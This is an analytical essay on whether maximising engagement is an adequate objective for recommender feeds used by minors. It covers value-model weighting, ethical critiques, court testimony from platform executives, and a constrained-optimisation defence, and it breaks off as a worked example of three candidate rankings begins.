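# Engagement Maximisation as an Objective for Platforms Serving Children

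## How a feed is ranked, and what it means to maximise engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows to a user. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products (Narayanan, 2023, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*), and social media companies adopted the technique in the 2010s. Earlier feeds had mostly listed recent posts from accounts the user followed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X now rank their main feeds largely by predicted engagement. Engagement means users' actions, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and coming back.

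Position in the feed matters because people see only part of what the feed could show them. Instagram reported that its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, when those posts came mostly from accounts they followed. YouTube can recommend any video on its platform, so the share its users see is close to zero.

A recommender system's objective is the quantity that engineers build and tune it to increase. Companies, critics, courts and legislators disagree about whether engagement is an adequate objective when the user is a minor (under 18). Some of this disagreement is about children, and some arises because "maximising engagement" can describe several different practices inside a company.

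### From billions of items to one screen

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of building a feed into four stages. In moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules. In candidate generation, it selects items that might interest the user from a stock that can run to billions, using a fast, rough method because close analysis of every item would take too long. In ranking, it gives each candidate a score. In re-ranking, it adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one account from filling the whole screen.

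Instagram's short-video feed follows this pattern. According to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description updated in November 2025, the system collects reels from accounts the user follows and reels similar to those the user has recently engaged with. A lightweight model narrows these to about 100. For those that remain, the system estimates how likely the user is to watch less than three seconds of the reel, watch it for longer than 95% of viewers watch reels of the same length, comment on it, reshare it, or follow its author.

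If people who behave like a user finished videos similar to the one being ranked, the system predicts that the user will probably finish it too. Age and location help when an account is new, but past behaviour soon matters far more because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that if someone spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, the company ends up with over half a million records of that person's reactions. A child who joined at 13 and used it that much would reach that total by 17.

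Companies have larger goals than clicks, such as advertising revenue and users who stay for years, but engineers can't use those goals to decide which video to show a particular child at a particular moment. They use engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something harder to measure, because software can immediately record a user's response to every item on the screen. Advertising gives companies a further incentive to maximise engagement, as Moehring and colleagues point out, since more time on a platform means more advertisements seen and more data with which to target them.

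### The value model

A single reel now has a handful of separate forecasts attached to it, and the platform needs one number to sort by. The formula that produces the number is the value model. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \times P(a)$$

Here *a* is an action such as finishing the video or liking it, *P(a)* is the predicted probability that this user will take that action, and *w* is the weight the company gives it.

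Suppose that a teenager could see either of two videos next. The model gives video A a 70% chance of being finished and a 5% chance of a like. For video B the figures are 45% and 15%. With a weight of 1 on finishing and 2 on liking, the scores are:

- Video A: (1 × 0.70) + (2 × 0.05) = 0.80
- Video B: (1 × 0.45) + (2 × 0.15) = 0.75

A goes first. If the company raises the weight on likes to 3, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.90, so B goes first. The order flips at a weight of 2.5. It changes because someone at the company decided that a like counts for more, even though the teenager and the videos are the same.

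The predicted probabilities for most actions on real platforms are much lower than these. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are useful in aggregate, even though they are poor for any one person and post.

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, describes the same weighted sum in the notes to its published ranking code. A neural network estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each post, among them liking, replying, reposting and pausing over it. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that is likely to make the user block its author sinks. The notes omit the values of the weights. Twitter did publish its weights in 2023, the first time a major platform had done so, but its engineers adjusted them so often that they stored them apart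 from the code, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

Weights can have unintended effects. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. It was meant to favour posts from friends and family, but content that provoked outrage gained reach instead. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan, who pieced this history together from leaked documents, suspects that this change rewarded posts that start arguments.

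Some systems have no fixed weights at the ranking stage. Engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network on examples labelled with those values. The network then estimates the value of showing a new item. Someone still has to decide how much a like is worth relative to a follow, but that decision is made before training.

### Learning from the response

Whatever the user does next becomes data for the following round of ranking. Engineers divide this data into implicit and explicit signals. Implicit signals are behaviour from which the platform infers interest, such as lingering on a video for nine seconds. Explicit signals are things the user deliberately tells the platform, such as by answering a survey or pressing "Not interested".

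Implicit signals dominate because they are plentiful. YouTube's researchers said in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-up clicks or surveys because they had far more watch history to learn from. YouTube also lists likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its signals, but says the homepage relies primarily on watch history. Narayanan objects that implicit feedback captures automatic reactions better than considered ones. A user may dwell on an angry video and regret it later, but the platform will have recorded only the time they spent on it.

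Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well TikTok users can remove an unwanted topic from their feeds, using automated accounts run on simulated phones. Each account first built up an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching every video on the topic among 200 in its feed. The researchers then made copies of the account with identical histories. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped videos on the topic, and others watched them and then marked each one "Not interested". Both methods reduced the unwanted content, and the button usually reduced it more, although users have to open the share menu or use a long press to find it. When accounts went back to watching the topic for a further 200 videos, many of their feeds filled up with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting.

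These were fifteen runs on new accounts with short histories, so they give little idea of how a teenager's feed would respond after three years of use. They do show that a deliberate request can lose its effect on the feed once the old behaviour resumes. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one sees the resumed watching as a change of mind or a lapse.

### What "maximising engagement" can mean

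The actions that count as engagement vary widely. Watching a video only requires the viewer to stay put, and a like takes a tap. A comment takes more effort, but it is ambiguous because people comment both on what they love and on what infuriates them. Returning to the platform three months later is not a response to any single item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) calls this last behaviour "retention" and uses "engagement" only for actions on particular items.

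These quantities can conflict. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that people tend to end intense sessions sooner, whether or not the intensity is pleasant. A platform that ranks for watching time therefore tends to show milder material than one that ranks for comments and shares, so two companies can both maximise engagement and produce very different feeds.

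The word "maximise" also needs a careful definition. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguish four places in a company where an objective can exist.

| Where the objective sits | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company or team goals | Whether the business or team is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
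| Longer comparisons, 6–12 months | Whether a team's changes helped, compared with users who never received them | Change in daily active users, views and quality |
| Launch tests, 1–2 weeks | Whether to release a change | Change in clicks, views and quality |
| Value model | Which item one user sees next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The launch test is usually an A/B test, in which the company gives an altered feed to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the existing feed. This is a sound way to find out what a change does within two weeks, but it misses slower effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen.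 A team with only two weeks of usage data would probably have misjudged either change.

Engineers also can't easily derive the right weights from the long-term goal. Learning which weights bring people back in a year would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus among platforms on how to do it. So even a company that wants to improve retention ends up ranking by clicks and time spent.

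A 2026 trial in Los Angeles shows how the levels get mixed up. A young woman had sued over social media's effects on her as a minor, and her lawyer showed jurors internal Meta "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. The lawyer contrasted these with Mark Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. He also acknowledged older time-spent goals, including a 12% increase over three years in a 2016 email, and said "we changed that", according to Good Morning America (2026). A projection of minutes belongs in the top row of the table because it is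 evidence of what management was watching, but it does not show what the value model rewarded.

Companies also dispute that their goal is simply engagement. YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. These systems also use quality scores and negative weights. "Maximising engagement" is best understood to mean that engagement is the largest term in the formula and the measure companies use to judge most launches, with other considerations added.

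### Where minors meet these systems

Most minors encounter ranked feeds on the same general platforms as adults. A 2024 Pew survey found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% TikTok, 50% Instagram and 20% Facebook. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory reported that nearly 40% of 8- to 12-year-olds use social media, although the large platforms generally set a minimum age of 13. A ten-year-old who enters a false birth date gets the ranking used for that false age.

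Evidence on how platforms rank for teenagers is scarce, and the best of it comes from litigation. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), found that Meta uses engagement-maximising recommendation algorithms for all users, including teens. It quoted an internal presentation from June 2023: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." This suggests that engagement counts for more in teen ranking, but the judgment doesn't include the weights that would show how much more. Narayanan, an expert witness, testified that very short experiments were the common practice at Meta.

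Teen accounts are a second setting. Instagram's version limits who can contact a teenager and what content the teenager can see, and lets parents set time limits, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. These controls operate outside the value model. They shrink the pool of candidates and can shorten the session, but the platform may still rank what remains by predicted engagement.

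Some products are made for younger children. YouTube Kids, for example, is a separate app with a filtered catalogue, which parents can narrow further to videos and channels they have picked. At that setting, the parent takes over candidate generation, and the choice of objective matters much less because there is little left to rank.

### Three senses of "adequate"

People who call engagement an adequate objective, or an inadequate one, may be making any of three claims.

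One claim, about accuracy, is that engagement tracks welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, now and later. If so, the items in a feed that a child finishes and likes tend to be the ones that do the child some good. This claim could fail even if no content were harmful, because likes and seconds watched might be too noisy to show which items benefit the child.

A measure that is accurate when nobody acts on it can become unreliable once software maximises it. Clicks were presumably a fair sign of interest on YouTube before the company ranked videos by them. Once it did, uploaders adapted to the ranking, misleading and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, and clicks became a worse sign of interest. YouTube switched to ranking by watch time in 2012.

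The last claim is about the aim itself. A parent could accept that a feed perfectly predicts what a ten-year-old will enjoy, with no harmful side effects at any setting, and still think it should aim at something else, such as learning or what the child would want on reflection, which Moehring and colleagues call long-term user value. Experiments can test accuracy and safety, but good results on both would not answer this parent's objection. Someone could also hold the reverse view, that a feed should give young people what they want but that clicks are a bad way to find out what that is.

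## How recommender-system ethics frames the question

Suppose a 12-year-old watches videos for two hours after school. Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, picks nearly all of them. When a parent asks about it, the child says it was fun. The platform has recorded two hours of watch time and a high share of finished videos, so by its usual measures the session was a success.

People who write about the ethics of recommender systems describe what might be wrong here in at least five ways, which come from different disciplines and differ on where the fault lies. Only one of the five, misalignment, is mainly a complaint about the objective. Someone who holds one of the other views could still object to the two hours even if the company replaced its whole value model.

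### Misalignment

Computer scientists usually say that the system optimises the wrong quantity. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, borrow the word "alignment" from AI safety research, where it means getting an AI system to act on the values of whoever it acts for. They found a common pattern in how large companies had modified their recommenders. Staff notice a bad outcome and name it, for example "clickbait". They turn it into something software can detect, usually by training a model on examples people have labelled. Then they adjust the ranking so that users see less of it.

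Companies have fixed a variety of problems with recommender systems, but they tackle them one at a time, and a fix can create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, ranking by time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive. Designers also have to notice a problem before anyone fixes it, so priority goes to the worries and moral views of designers, few of whom are children.

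In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis by researchers from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC among others, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain that they wrote about values rather than harms because a ranking system needs something to rank by. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true story goes first, and a platform that removed every dangerous video would still have to order the rest for a 12-year-old. Stray and colleagues treat engagement as a sign of value to the user, the platform or someone else, so they expect gaps between engagement and value. Other researchers have modelled formally how such gaps grow.

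On this view, users should judge the system after reflection, along with other people it affects. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues suggests showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month, giving them time to think, and asking how happy they are with it. The child's answer at dinner is weaker evidence of the same kind, because it came straight after the fun and concerned one afternoon. If the child saw the month's summary and was still content, the part of the complaint that concerns the user would mostly disappear. If the child was unhappy with it, the remedy would be to change what the system optimises, for instance by training it to predict such answers. Whether that can work over months or years is unsettled, and the 2022 synthesis lists long-term well-being as a major open problem. *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,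 2025) still calls for a shift away from optimising engagement.

### Autonomy and manipulation

All of this assumes that the child has preferences that the feed could match well or badly. Critics who focus on autonomy think the feed may have helped form those preferences.

*Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) is the standard survey. It sorts ethical problems by whether a system lowers someone's utility or violates a right, and by whether it does so immediately or exposes the person to a risk. It classes encroachment on autonomy as an immediate violation of a right. Because a company can violate a right without making anyone worse off, a 12-year-old's enjoyment of a platform doesn't settle whether the company has wronged the child.

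Recommenders can encroach on autonomy by nudging users in a particular direction, trying to "addict" them to a kind of content, or narrowing the options they see. Milano and colleagues add that a system can also do this less obviously, by helping to shape a user's identity as it keeps revising its model of that user, partly from what other users do. They also take up the anthropologist Nick Seaver's comparison of recommenders to traps. A trap works because its maker understands what the target wants, so the target is caught by acting on its own motives.

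Leavy (2022), in *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, applies the worry to children. If recommenders can change children's interests to keep them watching, and can do so in ways their designers didn't foresee, the effect across a generation could be large. If the 12-year-old used to look for drawing tutorials and now likes prank videos because of the feed, the child's enjoyment is real, but it is poor evidence that the change was good.

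Parents, teachers and friends change children's interests all the time, and most of that isn't manipulation. Milano and colleagues describe a range from helpful filtering through persuasion to coercion, but give no test for where a given feed falls on it. One possible test is whether the child would mind if they learned how the influence worked. This makes the child's judgement decisive, but it works only if the feed hasn't already shaped that judgement, which is hard to establish.

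The survey's remedy for lost autonomy is to show users how the system has categorised them. It is cautious about leaving the rest to user controls, because these shift responsibility onto users and give the most protection to the people who understand them best. A 12-year-old could learn from a settings page that the system has filed them under "pranks", but would probably use the platform the same way the next day. The remedy may be thin because engineers had given autonomy little attention. Only one of the computer-science papers surveyed dealt with it, while six dealt with inappropriate content.

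### Public health and product safety

Public-health researchers and plaintiffs' lawyers treat the app as a product and ask whether its design is addictive or otherwise defective, which does not require a theory of authentic preference. In American product-liability law, a common test of a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

New York City brought a case of this kind in February 2024, when it sued TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and YouTube, alleging that their recommendation algorithms exploit young people's mental health for profit and burden public health services (Machidon, 2025, *Beyond Algorethics*). The 2026 Los Angeles trial over Instagram's effects on a young woman is similar. Just as smokers' enjoyment does not excuse cigarettes, users' reports that they enjoyed a product carry little weight with the epidemiologists, regulators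 and juries who judge it.

On this approach, the two hours alone prove almost nothing, because safety is judged by how often problems occur. An investigator would want to know how many children who get autoplay find it hard to stop, and whether another design would reduce that number while keeping most of the fun. *Evaluating recommender systems with and for children* (Gómez, Charisi and Chaudron, 2021) summarises an experimental study in which Hiniker and colleagues observed 24 children aged three to five using video players. Features that let the children plan, or reminded them of what they had meant to do, supported self-regulation, while starting another video automatically could undermine it. The sample was small, though, and the children were much younger than 12.

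Machidon makes a stronger charge, that TikTok's executives knew its design was compulsive and gave the problem low priority. The charge relies on two other writers' reading of legal briefs, and litigants choose which documents to quote. This is a reason to examine the documents, but it does not establish how often children are harmed.

This way of thinking can also leave the objective unchanged. A regulator could require platforms to turn off autoplay for minors but let them keep ranking everything by engagement. Stray and colleagues note in their 2022 synthesis that researchers have also found broadcast television habit-forming, though it shows every viewer the same thing. If the problem is an endless stream, a better value model may do little to fix it. Machidon disagrees and wants the algorithms' priorities changed, complaining that current rules mostly require transparency and risk assessments.

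### Market failure

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) define the attention economy as two trades, in which users give platforms their attention in return for a service and platforms auction that attention to advertisers. They try to show why platforms could not defend these trades by replying that nobody forces the child to watch, that the child gets free entertainment and the advertiser gets attention, and that both return the next day.

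Castro and Pham take their test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who asked in 2010 what makes a market "noxious". A market can be efficient and still be noxious if it does extreme harm to individuals, if it damages society, if the people trading have weak agency, or if it exploits their vulnerability. Any one of these problems can make a market noxious if it is severe enough. Castro and Pham rate the attention economy high on all four.

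Weak agency means that someone in the market falls far short of a rational chooser, yet everyone treats their choices as binding. The paper's examples are young children and addicts. Castro and Pham then argue that apps weaken adults' agency too, relying on *Hooked*, a popular design manual by Nir Eyal. The manual describes a cycle in which a notification draws the user in, the user does something in the hope of a reward, the reward varies as a slot machine's does, and the user then adds something of their own, such as a photo, that makes a return more likely. The manual is better evidence of what designers intended than of whether they succeeded. The cycle also doesn't fit the two hours of video very closely, since autoplay requires no action from the viewer. The simpler half of the argument fits better, because a 12-year-old has less practice at stopping than an adult, and each further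 video counts in the market as a free choice.

Vulnerability is a separate matter. People are vulnerable when they need something so urgently that they can't bargain, like a worker who takes a sweatshop job because there is no other. Castro and Pham cite a survey in which 97% of American 12th-graders used social media in 2015, and a teenager who said that people who stay off it miss out on plans. Knowing about the risks doesn't help someone in that position. In a 2025 talk reported by The Bowdoin Orient, Castro called social media a product market trap, meaning that most users wish it didn't exist but have to use it anyway. He said exploiting such a trap was worse when children were in it. This argument applies strongly to a 16-year-old whose friends organise everything in a group chat, but to the 12-year-old only if the videos are what everyone talks about at school.

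Castro and Pham rely on the psychologist Jean Twenge's survey correlations, the timing of a rise in teenage depression, and a few studies of Facebook use to conclude that new media causes harm to individuals. Two years later, Stray and colleagues looked at research on social media and well-being and found conflicting evidence of both positive and negative effects. But if one criterion is enough, the argument from agency could hold even if the argument from harm is much weaker than Castro and Pham think.

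On this view, the public decides whether the trade is acceptable, even if the user is satisfied with it, as it decided that nobody may sell a vote. Castro and Pham's remedies follow the history of tobacco and include warning labels, perhaps an industry body that rates apps for screen time, and restricted access for children. They want labels because labels treat users as agents. This is in tension with their point that informed users still can't leave, though they could answer that cigarette warnings worked slowly, by changing what the public would tolerate. The label hardly matters for the 12-year-old, because Castro and Pham would rather keep children from forming the habit. A child who got access anyway would see content ranked the same way as before.

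### Children's rights

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in decisions that affect children. Someone arguing from rights asks whether a particular company met its obligations to the child when it built and tuned the feed, whereas a critic of the market condemns a kind of trade.

The rights can conflict. The convention protects children's privacy, but also their leisure, their play and their say in matters that concern them. Watching two hours of silly videos might be an exercise of the right to play. Gómez and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre and draw on UNICEF's guidance on AI for children, accept that protecting children online can conflict with letting them take part. They think recommenders could do children real good, especially those with no teacher to choose material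 for them, but warn that a system that recommends books by tracking what a child reads can easily become a surveillance tool.

Children, parents and teachers all have standing to judge, and Gómez and colleagues list them separately because each knows something different and can be wrong. Parents, for example, inaccurately report how long their young children spend on devices. Adults therefore have to consider a child's "it was fun" as evidence, but they don't have to treat it as decisive. Gómez and colleagues would also ask what the platform did with the data from two hours of viewing, whether the child had any real chance to choose the next video, and whether anyone at the company had considered children when it made autoplay the default.

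Part of the remedy is to test the system with children over the short and long term, and to involve them in designing it. One working example is StoryTime, a book recommender that its researchers designed with children. It learns preferences by showing pictures instead of asking for ratings. A rights approach doesn't supply a formula, so a company that accepted every right on the list would still have to decide how much exploration is worth relative to repetition, which younger children tend to like.

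### Whether engagement data could reveal the problem

A platform might answer all five sets of critics by promising to monitor its own data for signs of unhealthy use. In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) examined whether a platform could detect such signs. They took Kimberly Young's 1998 eight-question test for internet addiction, which was modelled on a gambling test, and worked out what pattern a "yes" to each question would leave in engagement data.

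| Sign of addiction in the test | Would it show in engagement data? |
|---|---|
| Thinking about the internet while offline | No |
| Needing more and more time to feel satisfied | Probably, as longer sessions with flat or falling satisfaction |
| Trying repeatedly to cut back, and failing | Possibly, as a long absence followed by heavy use |
| Feeling restless or low when cutting down | No |
| Staying online longer than intended | Mostly not, since the platform rarely knows the intention |
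| Risking a relationship, a job or schooling | No |
| Lying to others about the amount of use | No |
| Going online to escape problems or a bad mood | Mostly not, though a music service might infer mood |

Only two of the eight criteria would be likely to show in a platform's data. A diagnosis requires five, so the platform could not reach one from these data alone, even if it also guessed right on the two doubtful rows. Inferring a criterion from the data is also risky, because a gap in use followed by a binge may be a failed attempt to quit or a family holiday without internet.

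This was a reasoning exercise that used no data from real users, and researchers still dispute whether internet addiction is a clinical disorder. Some of the questions are also poorly suited to a 12-year-old, who may never have tried to cut back if their parents set the limits.

Docherty and Biega argue that nobody has settled what well-being is, so any proxy for it assumes a disputed definition. They don't propose the addiction test as the better measure. If well-being is pleasure, the child's afternoon included a good deal of it. If it means developing one's capacities, whether the afternoon was good for the child depends on the videos and on what the child would otherwise have been doing. Docherty and Biega give most attention to a third account, in which well-being depends heavily on circumstances such as housing, income and neighbourhood. If both parents work until six and there is nowhere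 nearby to play, telling the child to use the app with more self-control misplaces the responsibility, and a better ranking formula would help only a little.

### The missing child

Most of the remedies above depend on users being able to assess their own use of a platform. Judging a month of viewing against one's goals takes patience and some idea of what those goals are. Transparency helps people who can interpret what they see. Castro and Pham are a partial exception, since much of their argument is about children and teenagers, but even their labels are meant for consumers who can weigh a warning.

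The research behind these systems is also slanted towards adults. In 2021, Gómez and colleagues searched the papers of RecSys, the field's main conference, and found four with the word "child" in the title or abstract. A specialist workshop had produced 21 more. They concluded that adult needs drive most decisions about data, algorithms and interfaces. In *Some Things Never Change* (2025), Pera, Huibers and colleagues complained that there was still little research on how these systems serve or affect children, and that much of it covered only certain ages. Leavy had earlier noted that work on children and AI concentrates on the youngest, which leaves 12-year-olds with less attention.

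Part of the objection concerns evidence. Children's clicks are likely to be noisier than adults', according to the research that Gómez and colleagues review, and children are unlikely to give dependable ratings when they have to weigh several things at once, such as whether a video was accurate and whether it taught them anything. A child who says that two hours of videos were fun may be reporting that accurately, but the misalignment camp needs to know whether the time was well spent, and "it was fun" is a much worse answer to that question.

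Children's tastes may not be especially hard to predict. Schedl and Bauer (2019), in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, tested recommendation algorithms on data from the music service Last.fm and found that they predicted the preferences of listeners aged 6 to 18 substantially better than those of adults. They concluded that tailoring a system to listeners of 18 and under is worthwhile. They acknowledge that children who use Last.fm may be unusual, and results for music may not apply to video. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera have since used music and film data to investigate the opposite possibility, that algorithms trained on everyone's behaviour let majority tastes outweigh children's. Tailoring might correct poor predictions, but they are not the only complaint about these systems.

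The stronger objection is that good prediction can leave out harm to children. Ungruh and Pera (2024), in *Ah, that's the great puzzle*, observe that children get much of their media from recommenders built mainly for adults, and that nobody outside the platforms really knows what those systems show them. They want research to concentrate on harms, an approach that Stray and colleagues (2022) had already found too narrow. Both positions have merit. An engineer can't rank content by the absence of harm, but parents have good reason to want the harms dealt with before anyone debates the ideal feed.

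In *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, Ungruh (2025) describes a project at Delft University of Technology that aims to audit existing algorithms for whether their recommendations match children's preferences and for "non-maleficence", meaning whether the material is suitable given children's vulnerabilities. The project also plans to use simulations to extend both audits over longer periods. The title of a later paper from the same group, *When Preference Is Not Enough* (2026), implies that matching children's preferences is not sufficient.

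The 12-year-old's afternoon could pass an audit that checks items for taste and safety, because the child liked the videos and nothing in the story makes any of them unsuitable. The parent is bothered that the child watched for two hours and chose almost none of the videos. An audit would have to measure something other than taste and safety to detect that.

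## The case that engagement, kept within limits, is adequate

Defenders of engagement argue that behaviour is the best available evidence of what people value. The 12-year-old kept watching, finished most of the videos and will probably come back tomorrow. The parent's unease is one adult's judgement about one afternoon, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users needs a rule it can apply to all of them. Defenders could ask the parent what the platform should have measured instead. They would address harm by putting limits on the feed while keeping engagement as its objective.

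### From behaviour to value

The argument starts from revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that he also asked why people would keep using a product if they felt their experience wasn't good. On this argument, a user still returning after several months is better evidence of value than a click, because a misleading thumbnail can attract a click, while a user whom the app keeps disappointing has many chances to leave.

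Some of the best support comes from Jonathan Stray, a critic whose papers on misaligned recommenders appear in the previous section. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention and "not universally bad for users either". He thinks that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that engagement ranking often makes the product better.

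In experiments, users with feeds ranked by engagement consistently return at substantially higher rates than users with chronological feeds, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023). The evidence that users also like these feeds is weaker. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in a chronological feed, though less so for political tweets. Another way of ranking could still satisfy users much more, and findings about tweets may not apply to children's video feeds.

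Behaviour is also abundant and harder to fake than stated opinion. A teenager can say in a survey that they want more documentaries without giving anything up, but watching one for twenty minutes takes time they could have spent on something else. Few people volunteer their opinions. Stray told Hendrix that only about 1% or 2% of users touch the controls that platforms offer, whereas everyone who opens the app produces behaviour, including children too young to answer a questionnaire. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) accepts that engagement carries some information about value, but considers an explicit like better evidence than a click. A defender of engagement can agree and give likes more weight.

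The last step in the argument is the claim that no other measure works at scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who want platforms to make more use of other signals, acknowledge "significant technical barriers to scaling" them, including the quantity and quality of the data. These barriers are a good reason not to replace engagement entirely, but a weak reason not to supplement it. Platforms already survey some users about particular items and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. As Stray points out, this uses the same technology as predicting clicks.

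Platforms can't easily rank by retention because return visits are sparse, come late and depend only slightly on any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a search for behaviour within a session that could serve as a proxy. The researchers examined what preceded a lasting rise in visits among people who rarely used a service, which happened for about 4% of them. After adjusting for how much each person had seen, they found that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content still predicted the rise, while the association reversed for several shallower signals. Defenders can cite this as evidence that companies can improve engagement ranking without abandoning engagement as the objective, but it also means that some of the easiest actions to count may be misleading signs of retention.

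### What executives said their systems optimise

Zuckerberg testified that when Meta dropped its goals for time spent, its teams focused on "utility and value instead". If people use an app more than they want to, he said, "I don't think it's good for us in the long term" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). He also said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, which would leave the company little to gain from hooking them. But that figure leaves out what they are worth to Meta as future adults. According to an internal document from 2018, the company had to bring them in as "tweens" to "win big with teens".

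YouTube's vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, told the same jury that the service is "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, pressed him on a goal, set more than a decade ago, of exceeding a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow replied that YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, because it means viewers can't find what they want. Even if so, a viewer who scrolls less can still watch more. Goodrow's own children spend five to six hours a day on the platforms, which he called "very good" for them, according to the ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*. He evidently doesn't regard long viewing as harmful in itself.

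In a separate trial in Tennessee, Instagram's top data scientist said the company wants more "sessions" from teenagers rather than more time, but admitted that time was rising too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Sessions are still a form of engagement. Forty one-minute visits to the app count for far more on this measure than one forty-minute film, although many parents would worry more about the visits.

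All of these witnesses had an interest in the outcome, and some of the documents are hard to reconcile with their testimony. Luciano-Adams reports that in a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Still, the executives agreed that time matters only as a sign of something else, so their defence depends on inferring value from users' behaviour.

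They also argued that safety is profitable. The Instagram executive responsible for the algorithm told the Tennessee jury that protecting children is good for the company's bottom line, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. A 2019 Facebook experiment gives this claim some support. When the company removed the quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait, from the ranking, people used the platform less. But Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who joined Stray in the interview, said the benefit of such terms takes two years to appear, far longer than the usual launch test.

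### What minors get from feeds

The First Judicial District Court in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm teenagers, but also that they provide "a valuable service". The judge found that social media helps people stay in touch with friends and family, gives them news, education and entertainment, and helps members of marginalised groups find one another, especially those with no supportive or even safe community offline. The judge cited a child psychiatrist and a former primary school principal for the point about friends and family, and both had also described serious harm to children. The benefits are therefore largely undisputed, and the argument is about how much they depend on how platforms rank content.

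Of the benefits platforms offer, friendship depends least on a ranked feed, because teenagers can message their friends without one. When Meta (2026) announced new restrictions for teenagers under an agreement with state attorneys general, it exempted direct messages from the time limits so that teenagers could stay connected.

Isolated teenagers have more to lose than others if platforms stop using viewing behaviour to recommend videos. A gay 15-year-old in a small town, or one with a rare illness, may not know which accounts to search for and may not want to tell the platform that they are gay or ill. A recommender that uses their behaviour can find other people like them after a few videos. This is probably the best argument for ranking a minor's feed by what they watch, and it counts against a rule that would make every teenager state their interests first.

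The same matching can introduce children to adults who mean them harm. To prevent this, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to the minor. A defender of engagement can welcome the order, because it forbids one dangerous kind of match and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

### Engagement under constraints

That approach can be written as a formula. The platform looks for the ranking that produces the most engagement while every measured harm stays below a limit:

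$$\max_{\pi}\; E(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{H}_k(\pi)\le\tau_k\quad\text{for every harm }k$$

Here π is a ranking method allowed by the content rules, the default settings for teenagers and the parents' settings. *E(π)* is the engagement it produces. *Ĥₖ(π)* is the measured rate of harm *k* among minors, such as views of videos that promote self-harm, and *τₖ* is the highest rate permitted. The hat on the *H* indicates that the measured rate may differ from the true one.

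Suppose that a company has three candidate rankings for teenagers and counts one kind of harm:

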